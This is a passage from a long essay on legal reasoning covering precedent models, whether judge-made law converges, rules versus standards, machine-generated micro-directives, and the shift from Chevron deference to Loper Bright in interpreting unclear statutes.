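In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty add layers to the model. The lowest layer contains facts whose description nobody disputes. Higher layers contain more abstract factors, which people may dispute, and a decision about one of these can itself be a precedent. In their example, Emma asks for ice cream. She folded her clothes but left toys on the floor, and at school she handed in her homework but was inattentive. Jo rules that Emma tidied her room and so behaved well at home, that she misbehaved at school, and that good behaviour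 at home matters more than misbehaviour at school.

Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. If Jo's ruling concerned only folded clothes and inattention, it would not affect Max, since his case involves neither. But the layers classify both children as having behaved well at home and badly at school, so Jack has to give Max the ice cream. Canavotto and Horty also found the opposite effect, where removing the layers makes a precedent require one result in a later decision it had left open.

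Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, objects that the middle layers are not part of the law. He argues that judges have to resolve the issues that statutes and leading cases name, and that researchers invented the factors in between to describe how judges resolve them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the areas of law he discusses. But they are interested in reasoning about norms generally, and have proposed that a robot childminder could learn from parents' rulings in this way.

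Layers let courts apply an old decision to facts that nobody had encountered when it was made. For example, if a court has already ranked "invades visitors' privacy" above "useful to local shops", that ranking may decide a new case about a delivery robot's cameras. But somebody first has to decide whether the cameras invade privacy, and "privacy" has open texture too.

### How firmly a precedent holds

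A later court can also avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it. In another of Mullins's examples, a court rules that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry a dog. The court bases its ruling on the dog being the passenger's assistance animal and gives no weight to the fact that it was on a leash. A later court that does not want loose dogs on planes might say that the leash was essential to the first decision. The House of Lords similarly narrowed an old doctrine that protected employers when one employee injured another. It interpreted the earlier cases as applying only when the two employees were engaged in the same activity.

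Mullins proves that if courts can reread the reasons given in precedents without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. The court that kept out the moped said that its speed was enough, but a later court could reread that reason as speed and noise together, and then let the silent scooter in. Mullins responds by treating such rereadings as a limited kind of overruling, which needs a stronger justification than distinguishing does. This separates rereading from distinguishing in theory, but a court that rereads a precedent has a strong incentive to say that it is only interpreting it.

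The model also assumes that existing precedents are consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, call this unrealistic because courts sometimes contradict earlier decisions. They add each court's rank and each decision's date, which can determine which of two conflicting precedents a later judge has to follow. Their version also excludes precedents that a court has overruled and decisions that a court made without knowing of a binding precedent.

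### Whether decisions converge

Even if each precedent settles only a little, a long line of them might bring the law to a stable and sensible rule. Economists have studied this by asking whether judge-made law becomes more efficient, meaning that it leads people to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models appeal judges who have their own policy preferences and can distinguish precedents, though doing so is something of a burden to them.

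Suppose a court has made owners liable for bites by dogs of dangerous breeds, and a later judge who sympathises with owners dislikes the rule. If she can overrule it, she can shorten the list of breeds, and a judge who sympathises with victims can lengthen it again, without either considering anything new. If she can only distinguish the precedent, she has to point to another feature of the case, for example that the victim had been teasing the dog. She may be too quick to find teasing, but liability now also depends on something that affects how people can prevent bites.

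Gennaioli and Shleifer found that judges' biases distort the law, but that disagreement among judges also changes it and makes it more precise. On average the changes improve the law, because opposite biases partly cancel out and the added information remains. They named this result the Cardozo theorem, after the judge in *MacPherson*. Particular lines of cases can still get worse, and in an earlier version of the paper they reported that the law reaches fully efficient rules "only under very special circumstances". The improvement also depends on judges adding features that matter, since distinguishing cases by the colour of the dog would make the law more detailed without making it better.

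In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) later tested the idea of convergence by studying the economic loss rule, which prevents people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them, though she may be able to sue for breach of contract. If the rain ruins her furniture, she can sue for negligence over the furniture, because the builder has damaged other property. One argument for the rule is that people who can make a contract should use it to decide who bears such losses.

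The researchers collected all 461 decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 in which an American state appeal court considered the rule in a construction dispute. In all but 11, the person suing had a contract with the other side or could have had one, so the argument for the rule applied. The researchers read each opinion to see which legal rule the court adopted. Counting wins would have been misleading, because the disputes people appeal are not typical.

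They looked for convergence first on a rule with no exceptions, and then on a rule with only the exceptions that most states accept, such as the one for fraud. The law did not settle on either of these or on any other rule. It moved somewhat towards agreement in the first 25 years, but in the last decade courts increasingly created exceptions that few other states recognised. One of these allowed a claim when the person suing had no remedy in contract. Support for the rule grew in some states and shrank in others. Judges dissented unusually often when their court adopted one of the rarer exceptions.

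This is good evidence against the idea that judge-made law always converges, and it is notable because one of the researchers, Richard Posner, had argued in 1973 that judges have reasons to make efficient law. It is weaker evidence about a single line of precedents. State courts do not bind one another, so the sample contains many separate lines, and each could be stable while differing from the rest. But the researchers also report that some courts contradicted their own earlier rulings in cases that looked almost identical. They chose a disputed area on the border between contract and negligence, and they expect courts to agree faster on less controversial rules. American courts did eventually agree that manufacturers must take care not to injure strangers.

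The study also qualifies Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory. In their model, judges improve the law by adding features that distinguish one case from another. Every exception to the economic loss rule added a feature, and these additions moved the states further apart. Judges who distinguish freely may make the law more precise in each state without bringing the states closer together.

### A clause the Supreme Court gave up on

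In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that its attempts to interpret a clause case by case had failed. Federal law set a minimum sentence of fifteen years for anyone caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. The law's definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives. The disputed clause added any crime that otherwise involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

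The Court had already decided whether these last words covered four crimes. In 2007 it held that they covered attempted burglary, because the risk was similar to that of burglary. In 2008 it held that they did not cover drunk driving, which is dangerous but not "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" like the crimes on the list. In 2009 it relied partly on statistics to exclude failing to report to prison. In 2011 it used statistics and common sense to include fleeing from the police in a car.

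These results don't contradict each other, but the Court kept changing its mind about what made a crime similar to those on the list. In Horty's terms, the justices had not agreed on the factors, so a lower court facing a fifth crime could not tell which of the earlier reasons to use, and the lower courts went on disagreeing. One of Samuel Johnson's previous convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and nobody could say with confidence whether it counted.

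Scalia, writing for six justices, held that the clause was too vague to be constitutional. He wrote that years of trying to find its meaning had convinced the Court that "we have embarked upon a failed enterprise". Two other justices agreed that Johnson should win, but only because they thought the clause did not cover possessing a shotgun.

Part of the trouble was that the Court's earlier rulings required judges to ignore what the defendant had actually done and assess an imagined, ordinary instance of the offence. Scalia asked whether the ordinary burglar enters an occupied house at night or an empty one during the day. Precedents usually help because each records what happened to particular people, and a later court can compare those facts with its own, but rulings about an imagined offence supplied no such facts. Scalia said he did not doubt the constitutionality of the many laws that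 ask whether a person's actual conduct created a substantial risk. Alito, the only justice who would have ruled against Johnson, wanted to save the clause by applying it to what the defendant had actually done.

### The silver bird

Some concepts do settle, but how they settle can depend on which case comes first. The philosopher Mark Wilson gave an example in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). The people of an isolated island, who have never seen an aeroplane, watch one fly down and land. They call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds.

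Wilson then imagines that the plane had crashed in the jungle unseen and the islanders had found it later with its crew living inside. They would have called it a great silver house and denied that aeroplanes are birds. The islanders start both stories with the same language and beliefs, and they see the same plane. In both stories, they believe they are using "bird" with the meaning it has always had.

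Judges also often feel that they are reporting what the law already was, and Dworkin took this feeling seriously as evidence that the law was there to find. The islanders show that people could have the same feeling about either of two incompatible answers. Dworkin might reply that one answer is still better, because a plane has no feathers and lays no eggs. But a plane does fly, and the islanders had never needed to decide which of these features made something a bird.

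In the reason model, too, the result can depend on the order in which cases arrive. The judge who hears the first ambulance case decides whether emergency use outranks speed, and later judges inherit that ranking even if most of them would have chosen the other. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, each responding to the circumstances in front of it. He defends this method as a sensible way to combine many people's values, but does not think it has to produce a single best ranking.

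A court can reduce this dependence by thinking about cases that have not yet arisen. In *Johnson v. Calvert*, the woman who gave birth had agreed to carry the child for the couple who provided the egg and sperm. If the first dispute had instead been between an egg donor and a woman who gave birth to a child she meant to raise, the court could easily have ruled that birth makes a woman the mother. The genetic mother in *Calvert* would then have had to distinguish her case from that precedent. The California judges noted in their opinion that, in a case of egg donation, their test of intention would make the woman who gave birth the mother.

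Courts can also correct an unlucky first decision, as the federal court did when it changed its mind about the Cadillac. Wilson's islanders might likewise stop calling planes birds after watching people build one. But they wouldn't have to, and we use many words that people once extended in a similar way, such as "sail" for ships without sails. Someone who knew everything about the islanders' language the day before the plane arrived could not have said whether planes were birds, because that depended on where the islanders would first see one.

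## How much to settle in advance

A legislature that doesn't want the law to depend on which case comes first can make a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, that settles in advance what people must do. It can also enact a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and leave judges to decide afterwards what that required. Either way, somebody has to work out how fast is too fast. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice between rules and standards as a choice about when to do this work.

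### Paying before or after

According to Kaplow, a rule usually takes more work to write. Legislators who want to set a speed limit have to study roads and accidents before they can pick a number. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, usually takes more work to apply, because each driver has to guess what a judge would call reasonable, and a judge may later have to decide that for a specific road and night. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

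Most uses of a law never reach a court. Drivers, for example, choose a speed every day, and judges seldom review the choice. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out more easily what it requires. A rule may therefore improve driving even if a judge applying a standard would have reached the same answer.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 4*n*. The totals are equal at 30 uses, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

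This calculation leaves out the rule's mistakes. A speed limit of 55 forbids a careful driver to do 60 on an empty, dry road but allows someone else to do 50 in fog. Suppose such mistakes cost on average 1 more per use than the mistakes judges make under the standard. The rule then costs 100 + 2*n*, and the break-even point moves from 30 uses to 45.

| Number of uses | Rule | Rule, counting its extra mistakes | Standard |
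|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 102 | 14 |
| 30 | 130 | 160 | 130 |
| 45 | 145 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 4,010 |

If the extra mistakes cost 3 or more per use, the rule never becomes cheaper.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is. A rule can set different speed limits for fog, darkness and heavy trucks, and a judge can apply a standard crudely by looking only at the speed and the weather. People who complain that rules fit badly are often comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard. In the illustration, if writing exceptions that halved the rule's mistakes cost another 40, the savings from fewer mistakes would cover that cost after 80 uses.

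The standard's costs also change if courts follow precedent. Suppose the first case of each kind costs 4, and every later case of that kind costs 1 because people can look up the first decision. With *k* kinds of case, the standard costs 10 + 3*k* + *n*. If we ignore mistakes, it is now cheaper than the rule whenever there are fewer than 30 kinds, so the comparison depends on how much the cases vary rather than how many there are. But the people in each first case still have to act without guidance, and the first decision may be a bad one.

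In 1927 the Supreme Court decided a case about a driver killed by a train at a crossing. The law required reasonable care, and Justice Holmes thought the Court should say once and for all what that meant. Under his rule, a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop and get out to look. In 1934 the Court heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver who could not see the main track past some parked boxcars. Justice Cardozo pointed out that a train could arrive while a driver was climbing back into his seat. The Court limited Holmes's rule and left a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careful.

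The U.S. Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts from turning a standard into a rule. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), for example, it rejected the Florida Supreme Court's list of records that police had to produce to show that a drug-sniffing dog was reliable, and told judges to consider all the circumstances instead. In *Rules Against Rulification*, Coenen (2014) argues that the Court should impose such bans sparingly, because they shut lower courts out of making law and make it harder for the Court to refine its own standards.

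### A situation that will occur once

For a situation that will occur once, the rule in the illustration costs 101 and the standard costs 14. The real gap is wider, because nobody can write a rule for a situation they have not thought of. Whether an existing rule covers that situation is an accident of wording. The law on stolen motor vehicles, for example, did not cover McBoyle's airplane.

Unforeseen situations are common in total, though each may be rare. A single standard can cover a thousand different ones at a total cost of 4,010, while separate rules would cost 101,000 even if someone could list all the situations in advance. Legislatures therefore often write rules for familiar cases and add a standard for the rest. The savings disappear if judges cannot agree on how to apply the standard, as happened in *Johnson*.

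New technology often creates situations nobody foresaw. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) notes that courts often rely on standards when a technology's risks are uncertain, and favours a standard for judging how developers train language models on copyrighted work. It acknowledges that rules would give developers and copyright holders much-needed clarity but can quickly become obsolete. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds that from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, fear of an invention has repeatedly led legislators to replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". Negligence law supports this view, since Cardozo could apply it to a Buick without any statute about cars.

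The calculation leaves out harm that nobody can undo. A judge who decides afterwards can make a careless company pay damages, but this is little help if the company's one mistake has killed thousands of people. Licensing can avoid this problem, because an official judges the specific proposal before work begins, as under the British Act on embryos. But licensing causes delay, and it still requires a rule about who must apply, which was the issue in the dispute over cloned embryos.

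### Fit, evasion and fair warning

Standards fit unusual cases better than rules do, and they are also harder to evade. People can see what a precise rule forbids, so the makers of bump stocks could design a device around the words "a single function of the trigger". A ban on anything that makes a rifle as dangerous as a machine gun would have been harder to evade. But people who sold lighter triggers or larger magazines would not have known whether they were breaking it, and some would have given up a lawful business to be safe.

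Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that uncertainty can also make people obey a law that the state cannot afford to enforce. If drivers regularly do 70 where the limit is 55 and nothing happens, they learn that the police are not enforcing the limit. If the law requires only a reasonable speed, they can't tell whether the police are short of money or thought 70 was reasonable, so they may remain careful.

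The same uncertainty is unfair to people who want to obey. From the end of 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner. A police officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour, but gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court held that the law was too vague, and the legislature brought back numerical limits the next year.

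*The Rule of Reason in Property Law* (2013) replies that standards become predictable through familiar examples, precedents and presumptions. It notes that American property law moved from rigid rules towards standards during the twentieth century. It also notes that clear rules did not prevent confusion over who owned what in the subprime mortgage crisis, because owners had not followed them. This is a good answer where there are many decided cases, but it does not help the first person to face a new situation, who has no examples to consult.

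Another argument for rules is equal treatment, since a speed limit of 55 treats everyone who drives at 60 alike. But Endicott and Yeung (2021) point out in *The Death of Law?* that a rule's line could just as well have been drawn elsewhere, so the rule treats similar cases on either side of it very differently. A standard avoids the sharp line, but two judges applying it may disagree about identical drivers.

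Rules also restrain officials, which is why Schauer defends them. They do so only partly, because police officers cannot stop every speeding driver and still choose which ones to stop. Rules may have only a modest effect on judges as well. In an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, which *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeats with a GPT model, human judges followed the law more often under a rule than under a standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

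### Directives made by machine

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that legislatures will no longer have to make this choice. A legislature would enact a goal, and a machine would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible situations. The machine would then send each person the command that applied to her decision. A driver on a wet road at night might see "43 miles an hour" on her dashboard. Casey and Niblett call these commands micro-directives. They would be as clear as rules and as responsive to circumstances as standards, and Casey and Niblett expect them to work "without further legislative or judicial action". Weber (2023) describes a related prediction, the "legal singularity", in which anyone could enter the facts of a planned action into an algorithm and learn how the law applies.

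Easier prediction might instead make ordinary standards more popular. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers reduce the main disadvantage of standards, their uncertainty, by making it easier to find the law and predict decisions. Standards would keep their main advantage, that judges can develop them as new facts arise. In the illustration, if a machine cut the cost of using the standard from 4 to 1.5, the rule would need 180 uses to break even, up from 30. If the machine cut only the cost of writing the rule, from 100 to 25, the rule would break even after 5 uses. Language models can help with both tasks, so the result depends on which cost falls further.

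Researchers have begun to build parts of what Casey and Niblett described. *VERDICT* (2026) presents a system that predicts court judgments and distils past cases into a growing store of micro-directives. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that software should check coded law each time an AI agent acts, so that a change in the law would immediately apply to every agent. Social media companies have gone furthest, using language models to decide which posts to remove. Keydar, Mor and colleagues say in *Bending the Rules* (2026) that these models work through "rules by the millions", networks of tiny rules that escape the usual regulatory oversight.

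Law written as code is a set of very detailed rules, so it has the same trouble with unforeseen situations as other rules. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* predicts that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail because code removes the flexibility that legal language depends on. It compares them to the failed attempts to replace all standards with rules. The objection is weaker against a model that works out a new command for each situation.

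Endicott and Yeung object to that kind of machine too. They argue that micro-directives would be "the death of law", because law governs through general rules for which officials can give reasons. If a driver asks why her limit is 43 and the only answer is a pattern in the data, nobody has made a reasoned decision they can defend to her. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly argues that rules which adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. This seems too strong for traffic lights that respond to traffic, which also give commands to particular drivers. Endicott and Yeung accept that machines could manage some matters this way. Their objection matters more where people disagree about what the law should achieve.

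Somebody also has to choose the goal of a micro-directive. Casey and Niblett accept this in their work on contracts, comparing the parties to passengers in a self-driving car who choose the destination and leave the route to the car. A machine told only to prevent accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so the legislature has to decide how much safety is worth in travel time, fuel and pollution. Legislators who disagree about those values can still vote for a speed limit of 55, but they cannot give the machine a goal until they settle the disagreement.

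Even a precise goal covers only what its writers thought of. If they gave weights to accidents, delay and pollution, the machine could set a delivery robot's speed through a park, but it would give no weight to the privacy of the people the robot filmed. Its command would still be clear, and nothing in it would show that privacy had been left out.

A legislature could avoid stating a goal by having the machine predict what judges would have decided. This works best for disputes that courts have heard many times, and less well in new situations. A machine trained on the hospital committee's first five votes could give an answer about the leftover blood, but those votes would give no reason to prefer that answer to its opposite. If people obeyed the machine's predictions and stopped going to court, judges would also make no new decisions that could correct it.

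The designers could have the machine recognise situations they had not foreseen and refer them to a person, who would decide with the facts in front of her, as a judge does under a standard. Familiar cases would then take less work, but someone would still have to decide each new one when it arose.

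## Who should decide what an unclear term means

In August 1790 the French revolutionaries passed a law requiring judges to consult the legislature whenever they thought a statute needed interpreting. The revolutionaries distrusted judges because the high courts of the old monarchy had taken over powers that the revolutionaries thought belonged to lawmakers. One of their committees, whose report appears in Department of Justice Canada's *The French Revolution and the organization of justice*, wanted the "complete subordination" of the courts to the legislative power.

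### Sending the question back to the legislature

Sometimes the courts had to wait for the legislature to say what a law meant. The Tribunal of Cassation, the new highest court, could annul a judgment that misread the law, but another court then had to decide the case again and might read the law the same way. The Archives parlementaires, the published record of the French assemblies, give the rule adopted that November. If the Tribunal had annulled two judgments and a third court ruled the same way, the Tribunal could not consider the question again until the legislature declared what the law meant.

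In *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* (1801), Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted France's code, explained why referral had worked badly. Courts had been sending people to the legislature whenever they found the law missing or obscure. The legislature then made law for a dispute that had already begun, so its answer was retroactive and people could suspect it of favouring one side. Litigants faced long delays, and private quarrels distracted legislators from the general interest. Nobody could overturn the legislature's mistakes, whereas a higher court can overturn a judge's.

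The drafters thought the problem would remain however good the laws were, because thousands of unexpected questions arise as soon as a code is finished. They reasoned that a criminal court has nothing to judge if no law forbids what the accused did, but that a court must decide between two people who claim the same property even if no law covers their dispute. Article 4 of the Code, which Komárek (2011) quotes in *Judicial Lawmaking and Precedent in Supreme Courts*, therefore allows a judge to be prosecuted for refusing to decide on the grounds that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. France formally abolished referral in 1828, though Komárek notes that it had stopped working long before.

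Belgium adopted a version of referral in 1832. A paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives records the objection that the three branches of the legislature might disagree about what a law meant, leaving a lawsuit with no way to end.

These are good reasons not to ask a legislature to settle a question during a lawsuit, but they do not show that judges are the best people to settle it. In the twentieth century, American courts increasingly accepted government agencies' answers.

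### Chevron's two steps

The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution. The Act did not make clear whether a source was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant. If a source was a whole plant, a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit as long as it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states use the whole-plant reading, and an environmental group sued.

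The Supreme Court ruled for the agency in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and set out a two-step test. A court first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to find out whether Congress had answered the precise question, and if so, followed that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if the judges would have preferred another. Lawyers call this deference.

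Courts deferred to agencies partly because an agency's staff know its subject better than judges do. They also deferred because agencies are more accountable to voters. Choosing between cleaner air and economic growth is a political decision, and the EPA answers to an elected President, while federal judges answer to no voters. Later decisions added that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, courts should presume that Congress wanted the agency to fill it. This presumption of implied delegation gave the other two reasons their legal force, because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

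The Court later limited the test. Agencies got no deference on statutes they did not administer, or when they had not followed proper procedures. The Court also refused to defer on some questions of great economic and political significance. This grew into the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can exercise powers of that significance. In 2022, for example, the Court held that the EPA's power to determine the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it force a nationwide move away from coal. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of loans.

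The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and that Congress is unlikely to hand over such important decisions in vague words. Like the French rule, the doctrine returns a question to the legislature, but the court decides the case without waiting for an answer. The government loses, and Congress can grant the power later. The doctrine's main weakness is that there is no agreed threshold for when a question counts as major.

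### The single best reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made the owners of some herring boats pay for the observers the boats had to carry. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to overrule *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which says that a court reviewing an agency's action "shall decide all relevant questions of law".

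Roberts rejected the presumption that Congress implicitly delegates ambiguous questions to agencies. A statute may be ambiguous because Congress never considered the question or could not find the right words, and neither shows that it wanted an agency to decide. When a dispute involves no agency, he wrote, judges work out which reading is best, even if both are permissible. He saw no reason for them to do otherwise when an agency has an opinion. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024), his most important premise is that every statute has a single best reading, which Hart would have denied.

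Congress can still let an agency decide what a term means, either by expressly telling it to define the term or by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that give it discretion. Judges then decide how far that discretion extends and check that the agency has given good reasons. Even where Congress has delegated nothing, judges may be persuaded by an agency's reading, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. The firearms agency's reversal on bump stocks would therefore have counted against its new reading.

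Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that some gaps in statutes leave questions of policy. Congress once ordered two agencies to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. Somebody has to decide how many sightseeing flights that allows, over which parts of the park and at what hours. Kagan thought Congress had not really chosen an answer, so the only question was who should choose.

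Roberts is right that judges always settle on a reading when no agency is involved. But judges have to decide the case, as the drafters of the French Code insisted, so the fact that they settle on a reading may not show that one reading was best before they decided.

Kagan also argued that Congress had accepted *Chevron*. It had passed or renewed hundreds of statutes since 1984, and she knew of only two in which it had told courts not to defer in the usual way. This is fair evidence of what Congress expected when it wrote those statutes, but weaker evidence about older ones, including the Administrative Procedure Act.

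### When a chain of amino acids is a protein

Kagan's first example was the word "protein". American law regulates biological products, which include proteins, under a different statute from ordinary drugs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, but so are many smaller molecules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that a protein must have more than 40 amino acids in a "specific, defined sequence".

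Teva sells Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug made of a mixture of amino acid chains. Many of the chains meet the length requirement in the FDA's definition of a protein, but the order of their amino acids varies. Teva wanted the drug to count as a protein, which would have affected how other companies could get approval for copies. A federal court upheld the FDA's definition in 2020.

Dictionaries define proteins as large molecules made of amino acids, but don't specify how large they must be or whether the amino acids must be in a fixed order. The cutoff at 40 amino acids removes the vagueness about size, as an exact height would for "tall". Whether the order must be fixed is closer to a question of open texture. Genes fix the order in natural proteins, so biologists could describe proteins for a long time without deciding whether a molecule with no fixed order would count. The question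 became practical when chemists made such molecules.

Kagan doubted that many judges would feel confident deciding when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein", and joked that they would first have to ask what such a polymer is. Roberts replied that the parties and the agency can explain technical matters to a court. This answers the worry about judges' ignorance, since the FDA's scientists can teach a judge how amino acid chains of different lengths behave.

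The evidence may still leave several sensible places to draw the line. The FDA can show that 40 amino acids is a reasonable cutoff, but it would struggle to show that a cutoff of 45 would be a misreading of the word "protein". Under *Chevron*, the FDA's definition only had to be reasonable. To uphold it under *Loper Bright*, a judge has to find either that it is the best reading or that Congress left the choice to the FDA. The second finding seems more honest, but a judge who makes it too readily will be deferring to agencies much as courts did under *Chevron*.

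### How often agencies win

Barnett and Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, studied 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 per cent of all the readings and applied *Chevron* deference to 77 per cent. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the courts deferred. Deference probably did not cause the whole difference, because judges who already found an agency's reading attractive may have been more willing to call the statute ambiguous, and so to defer.

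The most cited count since *Loper Bright* is in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026), a report for the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the ruling. The Center's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* found that agencies won on the meaning of the statute in 57 per cent of the cases it evaluated, compared with about 70 per cent under *Chevron*, and that courts were applying *Loper Bright* in many different ways.

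A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* described agencies' win rates as "pretty consistent" so far. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, January 2026) reported that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A rate of 57 per cent fits "mostly", but it conflicts with "pretty consistent" unless the two sides counted different kinds of case.

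Agencies' win rates are hard to compare over time because agencies and their challengers adapt when the law changes. After *Loper Bright*, challengers may bring cases they would once have thought hopeless, which could raise the agencies' win rate if the cases are weak. Agencies may also give up their boldest readings of statutes. *Deference Realities* (2026) therefore starts with a theoretical model of what win rates can and cannot show about deference, before using language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal decisions.

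*Chevron* and *Loper Bright* can be easier to compare when courts apply both to the same dispute. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes a restaurant industry challenge to a Department of Labor rule. The trial court applied *Chevron* and upheld the rule, but the appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and struck it down.

These figures don't show which decisions were correct. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) presents the same fall to 57 per cent, over fourteen months, as a sign that judges are doing their job again, but a supporter of *Chevron* can see it as a sign that judges are overruling people who know more than they do.

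The evidence is better on one complaint against *Chevron*, that it let agencies keep changing the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports that Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack looked at agencies' readings of statutes that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld, and found that the agencies rarely reversed those readings.

### A power to regulate imports

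The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. In 2025 President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

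Roberts said a tariff differs in kind from other ways of controlling imports because it raises revenue, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. This was his answer to the argument that a tariff might seem milder than prohibiting imports altogether, which the Act allows. None of the nine powers the Act gives the President mentions taxes or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

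All six justices in the majority accepted these arguments, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The two groups could reach different results if a statute's words favoured the government but the stakes were just as high.

The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. This argument has some force, because Congress cannot clearly authorize a response to an emergency it has not imagined, and broad words may be its only way to prepare. Roberts replied that emergencies also give Presidents a pretext for taking power from Congress, which is a reason to expect clear words. Tariffs were also a poor example of an unforeseen response, because Congress had been imposing them since 1789. When it let Presidents impose them, it normally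 used words such as "duty" and set limits. Holmes drew a similar inference in *McBoyle* from the law's failure to mention airplanes.

### Who makes fewer mistakes

Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that agencies have "no special competence" in resolving ambiguities and that courts do. Kagan called this "malarkey" as applied to questions like the one about proteins. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, had based a theory of interpretation on competence in *Judging Under Uncertainty* (2006). He argued that most theories describe how an ideal judge like Dworkin's Hercules would read a statute, and that the best method for Hercules may be a bad one for real judges.

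Suppose that following a statute's clear words gives the wrong result in 10 cases out of 100. A judge who may depart from the words corrects 8 of these, but she also departs from them in 12 of the 90 cases where they give the right result. She makes 14 mistakes instead of 10, even though she recognises most of the bad results. To do better than always following the words, she would have to make fewer than 8 unnecessary departures.

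Schauer defends clear rules on similar grounds. Vermeule extended the argument to unclear rules. He concluded that judges should follow a statute's words where they are clear and specific, and otherwise defer to the agency. This saves judges' time, and he thought agencies would probably make fewer mistakes when filling the gaps.

The error rates in the example are assumed, and nobody has measured them for real judges or agencies. William Eskridge, a Yale law professor, criticised Vermeule for offering too little evidence about how the institutions perform. Vermeule answered that judges have to choose a method anyway, and that they should use a simple one when they can't tell whether a complicated one does better. But always using the court's own best reading is also fairly simple to state, and uncertainty about error rates does not show that agencies make fewer errors than courts.

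Barnett, Boyd and Walker found in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* that judges' politics affected their decisions less when they applied *Chevron*. This supports deference to agencies, though those agencies were themselves under the President's political control.

A deeper objection is that counting mistakes requires knowing the right answers. The FDA can test whether a copy of a drug works like the original, so its scientists are likely to make fewer mistakes than a judge on that question. But no test shows how much quiet in the Grand Canyon is worth giving up for sightseeing flights. If the statute does not settle that question either, an agency cannot be more accurate than a court, and the better argument for letting the agency decide is that voters can hold the President responsible for its choice.

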